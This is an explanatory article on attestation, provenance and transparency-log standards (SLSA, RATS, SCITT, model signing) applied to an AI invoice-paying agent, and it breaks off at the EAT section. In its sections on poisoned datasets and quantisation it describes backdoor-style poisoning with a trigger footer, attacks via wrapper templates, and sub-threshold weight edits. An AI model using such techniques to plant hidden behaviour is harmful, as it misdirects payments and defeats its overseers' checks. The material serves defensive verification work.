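# Attestation and Transparency-Log Standards for AI Systems: RATS and EAT, SLSA, SPIFFE and SCITT

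## What has to be proved about an AI agent, and the tools for proving it

Attestation and transparency-log standards specify how to produce signed evidence about software that outsiders can check without trusting the software's owner. Engineers wrote them for ordinary software, such as downloads, cloud servers and website certificates. Some of those engineers now apply the same standards to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Several of the standards come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards.

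Suppose a company's AI agent reads a supplier's invoice and pays 4,800 euros. Weeks later, the supplier writes that the money never came and that its invoice carried a different account number. The company's bank can confirm the amount and where it went. But only the company's own log records what the agent read, which version of it was running, and whether the agent sent the order or another program with the same password did. The company could have edited that log, and even if it didn't, it has no way to prove that. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, calls this a "first-party evidence problem" because the evidence comes from the party that ran the agent.

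To settle the dispute, the supplier would want answers to four questions, and a different family of standards bears on each.

- How did the agent's software and its model come to be? SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) describes a signed record of who built a piece of software, from what inputs and by what process.
- What was the machine running when it paid? RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) sets out how a machine reports its own state and how someone else judges the report, and EAT (Entity Attestation Token) is a standard format for the report.
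- Which program sent the payment order? SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program a name that it can prove.
- What did the company record, and does the record still read as it did then? SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) puts signed statements into a log that its operator cannot quietly alter.

### Digests, signatures and certificates

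All four families use the same few cryptographic tools. One is the digest, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data computed by a hash function. The usual function, SHA-256, turns an input of any size, from one word to a model file of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits, which people write as 64 hexadecimal characters. Even a small change to the input gives a very different digest. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The designers of SHA-256 aimed to ensure that nobody could feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. Someone who noted the digest of the invoice on the day it arrived can therefore tell later whether a given file is the same one, byte for byte. But a digest alone doesn't protect against the company, which can alter its log and compute a new digest of the altered version. Only someone who already holds the old digest will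 notice.

A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose the company signs the record "paid 4,800 euros to the account ending 3317 at 14:02". If anyone later changes 4,800 to 8,400, the check fails. The company also cannot easily disown the record, unless it can argue that someone stole the key. But the signature doesn't show whether the record was true. According to Toraman, a signed record of an agent's action shows only which key issued it and that its content is unchanged. The signature would still verify if the agent had made a mistake or worked from a forged invoice, or if the money had never arrived. The company could also sign a false record, or sign a second, more convenient version next month. A transparency log helps against a later second version, but much less against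 a record that was false from the start.

A public key is just a long number, so a supplier who receives one by email cannot tell whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Somebody has to vouch for the certificate's signer too, which produces a certification chain. In the example, an issuing authority inside the company signs the payment system's certificate, and a root authority signs the issuing authority's certificate. The supplier follows the chain up to a root it has already decided to trust. Nobody vouches for the root, so the whole chain depends on that decision.

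SCITT relies on the same mechanism. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943; Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) requires a log operator that receives a statement with a certificate to build the complete path from that certificate to one of the roots on its list before accepting the statement. It also notes that a signature may no longer verify once the certificate has expired, even though the signed item remains valid. This matters for a payment disputed months later, because the checker then needs independent proof that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

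### Signed tokens and the COSE envelope

Programs usually exchange signatures as part of tokens, which are small signed bundles of claims. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define a claim as "a piece of information asserted about a subject", written as a name and a value. A signed JWT is a string with three parts separated by full stops: a header that names the algorithm, the claims, and the signature. Their sample token has three claims, including an issuer, "joe", and an expiry time of 1300819380. This is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to a time on 22 March 2011, after which recipients must not accept the token.

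For the invoice agent, the company's login service might issue a token with these claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| iss | who issued the token | the company's login service |
| sub | whom the claims are about | invoice-agent |
| aud | who may accept it | the payment service |
| exp | when it stops being valid | ten minutes from now |
| jti | a unique number for this token | 7f31 |

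The payment service must reject a token whose aud claim names another recipient, and it can use the jti claim to refuse a token it has already seen. The 2015 sample token would be poor evidence in a dispute because it ends in a message authentication code, which both sides compute with the same shared secret, so the party that checks the token could also have made it. That is acceptable between two servers that trust each other, but a company in dispute with a supplier needs evidence that can convince outsiders, which requires a public-key signature.

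*CBOR Web Token (CWT)* (Jones, Wahlstroem and colleagues, 2018) keeps JWT's idea of claims but replaces JSON with CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), because JSON's text format was wasteful for small devices with low-power radios. A CWT replaces the JWT claim names "iss" and "sub" with the numbers 1 and 2.

A CWT is signed using COSE, the signed envelope that SCITT also uses for every statement. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)* (Schaad, 2022) gives the single-signer version, COSE_Sign1, four parts: a protected header, an unprotected header, the payload, and the signature. The signer encodes a fixed label ("Signature1"), the protected header, any extra data both sides have agreed to include, and the payload as one string of bytes, then signs that string. The verifier rebuilds the same string and checks the signature against it. The fixed label prevents a signature on one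 kind of COSE message from being passed off as a signature on another kind. The unprotected header is not signed, so other parties can add to it later without breaking the signature. This is why a SCITT log's proof of registration goes there.

In SCITT the protected header must name an issuer and a subject. For the invoice agent, the issuer would be the company, the subject could be the payment's reference number, and the payload would be the record of what the agent did. That record may contain bank details that the company does not want to send to a log operator. COSE permits a detached payload, which travels separately from the envelope, but the checker still needs the full content to verify the signature. The company can instead sign a digest of the record. IETF (2026) slides from the SCITT group's July meeting in Vienna describe a new standard for this, RFC 9995, in which the envelope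 holds the digest, the name of the hash function and, optionally, a pointer to the original. Anyone can then check the signature without seeing the record, and whoever later obtains the record can compare it with the digest.

Schaad's procedure ends with two checks outside the cryptography. The application must confirm that the key belongs to the claimed signer and that the signer has the authority to do what it is doing. For example, an invoice agent can put a valid signature on a payment above its spending limit, but it has no authority to make that payment.

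### Two meanings of "attestation"

"Attestation" has two definitions in this field, and Birkholz and colleagues give both. The first, from the US standards agency NIST, concerns hardware. A machine holds measurements in protected hardware, typically digests of the software it has loaded, and signs them digitally. Whoever requested the attestation then checks the signature and the measurements. The second definition comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, by way of NIST's guidance on software supply chains. In this sense, an attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that "fulfillment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Birkholz and colleagues advise writers to qualify the word so that readers know which meaning applies. The hardware kind is usually called "remote attestation".

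Confusing the two senses of "attestation" can mislead buyers and regulators. Suppose a vendor tells the company that its invoice agent "runs with full attestation". In the hardware sense, this means that a chip signed the digests of the software that loaded. It does not show whether that software compares the account number on an invoice with the one on file. In the conformity sense, it means that somebody examined the agent and declared that it meets, say, the buyer's rules for payment controls. That judgement is only as reliable as the person who made it, and it does not show which software ran on the day of the payment. A buyer who expects the declaration and receives the measurements will wrongly believe that someone assessed the agent. A regulator who demands "attestation" without a qualifier may get a signed declaration from one firm and a chip's measurements from another, and will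 be unable to compare them.

A log does not remove the ambiguity, since a SCITT statement can carry either kind of attestation and the log operator need not read the payload. Anton Sokolov of the Tyche Institute presented a boundary case at the Vienna meeting. An agent's logged record passes all of its checks: the envelope verifies, the log contains the record, and the digests match. The accompanying hardware report has a valid signature and refers to the right session, but it lacks the fresh random number (a nonce) the checker asked for, so it may be an old report. Because the record's checks do not support the claim about the machine, Sokolov's rule is to keep the record as verified, reject that claim, and report which check failed.

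### RFCs, adopted drafts and individual drafts

Sokolov's case combines two proposals for agent evidence. Both are individual drafts, as are most of the AI-specific texts in this field. IETF documents come in three ranks that carry very different weight, and newcomers can easily confuse them because drafts and finished documents have almost the same layout.

| Rank | Who controls the text | How to recognise it | SCITT documents, late November 2026 |
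|---|---|---|---|
| RFC | nobody; the text is final | a number, such as RFC 9943 | 1 |
| Adopted working-group draft | the working group, by rough consensus | file name begins "draft-ietf-" | 3 |
| Individual draft | its author | file name begins "draft-" and usually the author's surname | 39 |

RFC stands for Request for Comments, a name dating from 1969. According to the IETF's *About RFCs* page, an RFC never changes after publication, and confirmed mistakes are listed separately as errata. RFC 9943 already needs an entry there, since five of its printed examples do not parse. Some RFCs are only informational or experimental, and the IETF's *Not All RFCs are Standards* describes the belief that every RFC is a standard as a widespread misconception. RFCs on the standards track start as Proposed Standards, and a few become Internet Standards after successful use. COSE is an Internet Standard.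 RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, a level that usually requires neither an implementation nor operating experience, according to Salz and Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (2026). These levels do not apply to SLSA and SPIFFE, which come from outside the IETF.

A working group adopts a draft when its members broadly agree to take it on, and from then on the group can change the text however it decides. Farrel and Crocker (2014), in *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups*, stress that adoption is not approval and does not guarantee an RFC. SCITT has three adopted drafts. Jon Geater asked the group to adopt one of them, on an additional log structure, in July 2026, and by 21 November it was listed as a group document. All three drafts are about how logs work, and none is about AI.

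Anyone can write an individual draft. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, drafts have no formal status and should not be cited in formal documents. They expire after six months unless the author posts a new version. Toraman's proposal for recording agent actions is a typical example. Its header could mislead readers because it gives the intended status as "Standards Track", which is the author's hope. The IETF's database lists no intended status or publication stream for it. A draft's odds of becoming an RFC are hard to state exactly because the process may take years, but the IETF counted 3,274 drafts and 208 published RFCs in 2025.

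The number of such drafts is growing fast. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, in a copy from about June 2026, listed 8 related drafts. The IETF list of late November had 39, and 19 of them have AI or agents in their titles. A company that relies on one of these drafts in a contract risks having it change or be discontinued. The second version of Toraman's draft tightened the rules, so some records that a lenient checker would have passed under the first version are now malformed. One of the 39, "Attested Agent Payment", has a title that comes close to describing the invoice agent's problem, but it is now a two-page notice that its author has discontinued it.

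## Build provenance: SLSA and signed AI models

The invoice agent that paid 4,800 euros ran software that somebody had built earlier. If a dishonest developer had added a line that swaps account numbers, even a perfect record of the payment would only show the altered program running. SLSA covers the build stage. Google published it in 2021, after using an internal predecessor, Binary Authorization for Borg, for about a decade. It soon gave the specification to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), as Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues recount in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024).

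The current version of SLSA is 1.2. SLSA (2025) announced it in November 2025, saying that it was compatible with version 1.1 and added levels for source code. In June 2026, a banner on SLSA's *Security levels* page still pointed readers to 1.2. A working draft from SLSA would add levels for dependencies, the outside components that a build pulls in.

### The build levels

SLSA centers on signed build records, which it calls provenance. Because an attacker can forge these records, SLSA grades builds by how hard the forgery would be.

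| Level | What it requires | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| Build L1 | The build platform automatically records the builder, the process and the main inputs; the record may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code | Anyone willing to write a false record |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates the record and signs it | Changes to the artifact after the build | Attackers who reach the signing key or interfere with the build while it runs |
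| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build by insiders, other customers of the platform or thieves with stolen credentials | Bad source code, and an attacker who takes over the platform itself |

In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where customers downloaded it. With SLSA Level 2 provenance, customers who checked could have detected the file, because no trusted builder had produced it. But at Level 2, a developer who can add a line to the build script may be able to read the signing key and sign a false record, which Level 3 prevents. The SolarWinds attackers compromised the build platform itself, so that it injected malicious code during each build. According to SLSA, higher levels only make such an attack more difficult. Someone with full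 control of a platform could still sign false provenance that passes every check.

A SLSA level applies to a single build, not to its dependencies, so an agent built at Level 3 can contain a library with no provenance. SLSA allows this so that teams can start with their riskiest component instead of waiting for everyone upstream. SLSA also doesn't cover code quality or producers who deliberately ship malicious software. The last exclusion matters in the invoice dispute because the company both builds and runs the agent, so it could build one that misdirects payments and still reach Level 3. The provenance would still help the supplier by tying the agent to a particular version of the source code, which a court-appointed expert could read.

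### A provenance record for the invoice agent

The company ships its agent as a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. SLSA recommends writing the image's provenance as an in-toto statement. in-toto is an open framework for signed claims about the steps of a software supply chain. Each statement has a subject, which identifies an artifact by its digest, and a predicate, which holds the claim. in-toto allows many kinds of predicate, and SLSA defines the one for builds. The invoice agent's provenance might contain the following.

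| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Name and digest of the finished artifact | invoice-agent image, SHA-256 digest 9c41… |
| buildType | The template for the build process | The company's container workflow, version 1 |
| externalParameters | Inputs that a user of the platform can set | Repository "invoice-agent", branch "main" |
| internalParameters | Settings made by the platform (optional) | Type of build machine |
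| resolvedDependencies | What the build fetched, with digests | Source commit 7d2e…, base image, PDF library |
| builder.id | The platform that ran the build | The hosted build service, in its Level 3 mode |
| metadata | Run number, start and finish times (optional) | Run 5512, 3 March, 09:14 to 09:21 |

The external parameters need the most care because anybody who can start a build can set them. SLSA therefore treats them as untrusted and requires the consumer to check them. At Level 3 the list must be complete, and outsiders must have no other way to influence the build. The record also needs resolvedDependencies to identify the exact source by its commit digest, because the branch name "main" points to a different commit each time a developer merges a change.

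The builder.id field is a single URI that represents everything the consumer has to trust for the record to be true, including the hardware and the staff who run the service. If a platform offers both a strict and a lax mode, each must have its own ID.

The consumer here is the company's deployment system, which decides whether the image may run. Beforehand, an administrator configures its roots of trust: which builders it recognises, and up to which level it trusts each of them, as SLSA's *Build* guidance on verifying artifacts describes. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, in its version 1.0 text, makes checks of the builder, the signature and the build's parameters compulsory. With the digest comparison that ties the record to the image, they amount to this:

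1. Compute the digest of the image and compare it with the subject.
2. Verify the signature, and confirm that this signer may sign for this builder. GitHub can sign for GitHub's build service but not for Google's.
3. Look up the builder in the list of trusted builders and read off the level.
4. Compare the build type and the external parameters with the expected values, and reject the image if it has parameters that nobody expected.

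Suppose a developer changes the agent on a laptop, builds an image there and uploads it. The check fails because no trusted builder signed provenance for that digest. A cleverer developer runs the altered code through the official build service from a private branch called "hotfix". Now the digest matches, the signature verifies and the builder is on the list. Only step 4 catches the change, because the deployment system expected "main". A company that checks signatures and skips the parameters has therefore bought very little. (The subject digest has a later use as well, as a reference value for judging what a machine is actually running.)

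### The source track

If the same developer gets the bad line into "main", all four checks pass. Version 1.2 introduced the source track for this case, and SLSA's *Source* requirements define its four levels. Source L1 requires a version control system. L2 adds a history that nobody can rewrite and a record of each change and its author, made at the time of the change. L3 requires the organisation to enforce its own technical rules on protected branches, such as requiring tests to pass before a merge. L4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change. A contractor redirected cryptocurrency from the SushiSwap project with a single malicious commit, and SLSA cites that theft as one that two-person review could have caught.

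The specification defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer cannot count as one of the two required. However, it lets an organisation exempt "trusted robots", such as a bot that updates dependencies, from the review rule. An organisation that switches off mandatory review, even for an afternoon, can claim that control again only from a new starting revision.

The source track is less settled than the build track. SLSA lets each hosting platform choose its own format for source provenance and defines a common format only for the summary. The list of level codes for that summary stops at 3, although the track has four levels.

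### When the build is a training run

The image's provenance covers the agent's own code. The language model that read the invoice usually comes from somewhere else, as many gigabytes of files that the agent loads when it starts. SLSA defines an artifact as any immutable blob of data, which includes a model. But version 1.2 has no levels written for models, so anyone applying it to training has to decide which parts of training correspond to SLSA's terms. A reasonable mapping looks like this.

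| Field | Container image | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The image's digest | One digest that covers all the model's files |
| buildType | Container workflow | Training or fine-tuning pipeline |
| externalParameters | Repository and branch | Version of the training script, learning rate and other settings, names of the datasets and base model |
| resolvedDependencies | Commit, base image, libraries | Commit, digests of the datasets and base model, training framework |
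| builder.id | Hosted build service | Training platform, with its storage, scheduler and administrators |

SLSA's term "source" fits AI models awkwardly because it covers only artifacts that people wrote or reviewed. The training script qualifies, but terabytes of scraped text that nobody has read do not, and neither do the model's weights, which nobody wrote. SLSA therefore records datasets as dependencies. Even at Build L3, the list of dependencies is only "best effort", the weakest guarantee of any field, although Chaudhuri and colleagues call datasets arguably more important than the code of the model's architecture.

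Level 3 assumes short, isolated runs with no access to the signing key, but a large training job runs for weeks on shared machines, stops when hardware fails, and resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. Someone who swaps the checkpoint between two sessions changes the final model. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a signing library that can sign every checkpoint, but the option was off by default because checkpoints are huge and signing them delays training. They acknowledge that the higher build levels are particularly hard to reach for models, because training is long, resource-intensive and difficult to sandbox.

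Their account of Google's own practice dates from April 2024. For ordinary software, Google's controls let a program run in production only if several people had approved the code and a hardened system had built it. For models, Google was then adopting signed SLSA provenance that binds each model to the service account that trained it. An insider could no longer overwrite the weights without detection. Recording the training data was harder, and the paper weighs three methods:

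- Logging inside the software libraries that read datasets. This gives clean records but misses any job that reads data another way.
- Mining the storage system's access logs. These logs are complete, but engineers struggle to match low-level file reads to a particular model.
- Running every job in a sandbox that blocks and records access to anything outside a declared list. The authors call this the ideal, but it works only if the organisation forces every team to use it.

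Google was exploring the use of its existing access logs, but it recommended that every organisation begin by giving each version of each dataset and model a unique, unchanging identifier, because provenance is difficult to add to training workflows later.

### Signing a model that consists of many files

Provenance for a model needs one digest in its subject field, but a model is rarely one file. It includes weights, often split across dozens of files, a configuration, and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If the developer signed each file separately, a user could end up with validly signed weights and a validly signed tokenizer from different releases. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) avoids this problem. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that recommends the format, describes the procedure.

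1. Compute the digest of every file. For very large files, digests of separate portions allow the work to run in parallel.
2. List all the digests in one manifest and put it into a fixed form, so that the same model always produces the same bytes.
3. If other documents, such as SLSA provenance, need to refer to the model, compute a single root digest at this stage.
4. Write the manifest as an in-toto statement and wrap it in DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which does a similar job to SCITT's COSE envelope.
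5. Sign it, and store the signature with the certificate or key needed to check it.

The user verifies the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. Someone who uses only one of several file formats in a release can check just the files in that format. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model doesn't need to be repackaged. OpenSSF lists company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys among the accepted ways to sign.

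The other way is Sigstore, a free public signing service. The signer proves an identity and receives a certificate for a key that soon expires, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signing, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests building its library into training frameworks, so that the ordinary command to save a model would also sign it.

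A manifest protects only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the wrapper templates around a model when the publisher has signed only the weights, which is common. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates as freely editable code. For the invoice agent, a changed template could matter as much as a changed weight.

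The coalition's paper sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim attributes a quality to the model, such as "this model extracts the right account number from 99 per cent of test invoices, as attested by the vendor". Consumers decide whose claims to believe and withdraw trust from anyone caught making a false one. The paper also outlines three stages of adoption: signing the model files, linking each derived model's signature to those of the models it came from, and making structured claims that software can check against a company's policy. It advises signing a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could alter it before publication, and verifying the signature again just before loading.

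The paper overstates the benefit of signing when it suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, which might make it easier to hold the producer responsible.

### Bills of materials and admission gates

A related document, the bill of materials, lists what an artifact contains. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, now have versions for AI that list models, datasets and configurations. SLSA treats bills of materials and provenance as complements, because the first lists components in detail and the second describes how a build ran. However, developers often fill in AI bills of materials by hand, in which case readers have to trust that the developers listed the contents accurately.

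*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that writes the inventory itself. Users upload data, a model and settings through a restricted interface, and cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, computes digests of the inputs and outputs, and signs both a CycloneDX inventory and an in-toto record. Producing these records took about 0.4 seconds per run, whether training lasted 13 seconds (5 passes over the data) or 231 seconds (100 passes). This is encouraging, but more passes over the same data do not enlarge the files, so the timings don't show how long hashing terabytes would take. The tests also ran on only one machine, with a consumer graphics card. The platform supports only certain TensorFlow jobs. Its limits on jobs and user code make its records believable, but developers of large language models would find it hard to work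 under them.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose using such records in a gate that every model must pass before a company trains on it, fine-tunes it or deploys it. The gate takes in two bundles of signed claims. Training claims cover the lineage of data and code, the software environment, the settings and the hardware. Release claims cover the file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the model and records why. In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no signer, in a format that can run code on loading, and the gate quarantines it until someone repackages it or supplies provenance. The four-page position paper reports no measurements, only a plan to test coverage, delay and false alarms, so it does not show how often the gate would quarantine a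 real team's models.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, which calls NGC the first major hub to do so. Adoption is weaker elsewhere. Hugging Face, the largest open hub, has long let developers sign uploads with personal GPG keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably because managing the keys is tedious.

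Signing is also of little use if nobody verifies the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checks were still manual when servers downloaded models, even for NVIDIA's signed models. An add-on that Red Hat distributes can verify a signature before a model starts, but only for workloads that an operator has labelled. Size is another obstacle, since some models exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that CPUs are too slow to sign and verify models at every stage, and proposes computing the digests on the GPUs that already hold the model.

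### Checking a model by rebuilding it

Users of ordinary software can avoid trusting the builder by rebuilding the program elsewhere and checking whether the bytes match. Over 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a large Linux distribution, can now be reproduced this way on the most common processor type. Models are much harder to reproduce, and the difficulties begin well before training.

Many users run a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, to fit on cheaper hardware. Usually a third party makes the copy. It has a new digest, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, of which 198 contained model files. None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat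 the quantisation under known conditions and compare the bytes. All of them lacked a record of the build environment, for which GGUF has no field. At most 148 had the original weights and any calibration data available somewhere, and that count accepts the parent model's weights for a fine-tuned model. Only 111 met a stricter rule that the repository itself must supply a full-precision file.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight published files from the information on the files' description pages, and one matched. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched on x86 processors. The details were the exact number format of each block of weights and whether the compiler had fused multiplications and additions into single steps, which changes the rounding. In a separate test, turning fusion off made all four formats agree across both processor types, with no detectable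 loss of quality. They also recomputed a calibration file, which records which weights matter most for quantisation, from the same text, but none of its 186 entries matched the published values exactly.

Liu and Tsai show that a checker cannot safely dismiss small differences as rounding. They edited a few weights by amounts below their detection threshold, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of three prompts. They propose that whoever quantises the model sign a manifest of the inputs: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and parts such as the tokenizer. Independent parties would repeat the quantisation and publish the results in a public log. SLSA provenance already has fields that could hold these items, but none of the specifications they examined requires the calibration file and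 a usable description of the environment.

Fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, also produces a new digest. The coalition's chain of signatures is the natural way to handle this, with the base model listed as a dependency of the new one. SLSA levels don't carry over from a base model to its fine-tuned version, so a fine-tuned invoice model at Build L3 could still descend from a base model of unknown origin. Someone has to trace the chain back and judge each link.

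A full training run is rarely practical to repeat exactly, because it involves far more arithmetic than quantisation and is spread over many processors whose timing varies. Proof-of-Learning, which *SciCheck* (2026) summarises and adapts for scientists, repeats only parts of the run. The trainer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs some of these stretches and compares the results. Researchers later found ways to fabricate logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training, which undermines it as proof against a determined cheat.

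SLSA treats reproducible builds as one option rather than a requirement, so a model that nobody can rebuild could in principle still reach Build L3 if the training platform were good enough. The consumer would then be trusting the platform. Google (2025) makes a similar assumption about signing, which protects a model's users if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. SLSA lists reproducibility as an idea for a future Build L4, but most trained models would probably fail such a requirement.

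### Secret datasets and poisoned ones

Even a perfect training record would be of limited use to the supplier, who probably could not see the data. A developer can publish a dataset's digest without publishing the dataset. This commits the developer to one version, which an auditor with access could later confirm, but everyone else learns nothing about the contents. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how detailed the record should be. It could range from the dataset's address alone to an encoding of every example, which would let a checker tell whether a particular document was in the training set.

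*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that a fine-tuning run used data with the declared provenance and followed a declared policy. It also describes work on proving statistical properties of a training set, such as its overall make-up, while keeping the examples private. Both kinds of proof would tell an outsider more than a digest alone, but neither lets the outsider read the data and notice something odd.

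The remaining weakness is that these checks can't detect a poisoned dataset, which has a valid digest like any other. Suppose an attacker plants a few hundred invoices in the training data so that the model reads out the attacker's account number whenever it sees a certain footer. The training platform records the dataset correctly, the developer signs the model, and every check passes. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that malicious but well-formed data evades their platform. Repeating a quantisation exactly doesn't help either, because an honest quantisation of a maliciously prepared model reproduces perfectly, as Liu and Tsai note. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) concludes more generally that nobody should automatically treat such attestations as proof of safety or human approval.

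The proposed defenses add measures beyond the signature. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend cleaning imported data early and recording each cleaning step, which can reveal an insider's changes. The coalition's property claims can include signed test results, but a test will miss the fault if its inputs never contain the footer. Tan and colleagues propose quarantining models with weak evidence and restricting their network access and permissions after deployment. Provenance is most useful after someone has found the poisoned data, because the company can then look up all the models trained on that dataset, withdraw them, and check which invoices they read.

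## Remote attestation: the RATS architecture and the EAT token

Build provenance ties a software image to its source code, but it cannot show that the server that paid the 4,800 euros was running that image, because anyone with enough access could have started a different one. Remote attestation addresses this by having the server sign a report of the software it loaded, using a key that the software should be unable to access.

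Chip makers have their own versions of this procedure, often with their own report formats. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in January 2023, gave the field a common set of terms. This informational RFC describes roles and the messages that pass between them but defines no file format or protocol, so following it does very little to ensure that one vendor's product works with another's. It also distinguishes trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. Attestation supplies information about trustworthiness, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the system.

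### Who does what

| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and signs an attestation result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The payment service |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies known-good values | The build team, with the image digest 9c41… |
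| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging evidence | The company's security team |
| Relying party owner | Sets the rules for acting on results | The payment service's administrator |

One organisation may hold several roles, and here the company holds all of them except the chip maker's. This is fine when the company is checking its own servers, but much less useful to the supplier, because the security team could write a policy that approves any image, and the verifier would then sign a favourable verdict. The supplier would want an outside verifier, or the raw evidence, endorsements and reference values so that its own expert could repeat the appraisal.

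Within the attester, Birkholz and colleagues separate the target environment, which is the software under examination, from the attesting environment, which measures it and signs the result. Without that separation, a tampered agent could write its own clean report. An ordinary computer builds the separation in layers. Code in read-only memory computes a digest of the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each layer must be unable to alter what the layer below recorded about it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, called a root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's word that it is sound.

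If the kernel does not continue the chain of measurements, the evidence covers the operating system but not the invoice agent. A buyer should therefore ask which software layers the measurements cover.

### One exchange, from nonce to decision

1. The agent asks the payment service to pay 4,800 euros. The payment service gets a nonce, an unpredictable number, from the verifier and passes it to the server.
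2. The server's attesting environment collects its claims. It reads some of them now, such as whether a debugger is active. Others, such as the digest of the agent's image, it recorded when the image started.
3. It puts the nonce and the claims into one message and signs it with its attestation key. This is the evidence. The payment service forwards it to the verifier without reading it.
4. The verifier checks the nonce and the signature. To know whose key made the signature, it uses the chip maker's endorsement, for example a certificate for a key whose private half exists only inside that chip. It then compares the claims with the reference values under its owner's policy.
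5. The verifier signs an attestation result and returns it.
6. The payment service checks the verifier's signature, applies its own policy to the result, and pays or refuses.

A policy can check evidence against a range of reference values, such as any firmware from version 7 upwards, or against a set, such as the digests of the last two releases. Splitting the judgement between steps 4 and 6 also keeps the payment service simple. The service needs to recognise the verifier's key but not every chip maker's, and a verifier can translate each chip's own form of report into common terms.

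An endorsement shows that a genuine chip signed the evidence, but not who owns the chip. A thief who obtained the company's image could run it on another server of the same model, and the digests would match. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about office laptops, noting that a company may want only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The verifier can list the keys of particular machines, or the company can run its own endorser for the machines it owns. SPIFFE covers workload identity, which proves which program on the machine is calling.

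### Carrying the verdict or asking for one

The exchange above follows what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, named for the way an employer checks an applicant's history with the source. In their passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier in advance, receives the signed result, and shows it to any relying party that asks, much as a traveler shows a border officer a passport rather than the birth certificate behind it.

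The choice of model affects which formats the parties must agree on. In the passport model, many relying parties must be able to read the same kind of result, but only the server and verifier need to agree on the evidence format. In the background-check model, the evidence can have any format because the payment service only forwards it, but the service must still be able to read the result.

The two models also differ in privacy. In a background check, the payment service handles the raw evidence, which may list exact firmware versions. An attacker could use these to target machines with weak firmware. The passport model hides those details from relying parties. It also lets payments continue for a while if the verifier goes offline, since the server already holds a result. However, that result describes the server only as it was when the verifier issued it.

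I expect the background-check model to be worth its extra messages for a single payment of several thousand euros, and the passport model to suit a service that answers thousands of small requests an hour. The same server can use both models, and a relying party that has run a background check can return the result to the server for use elsewhere.

### The Entity Attestation Token

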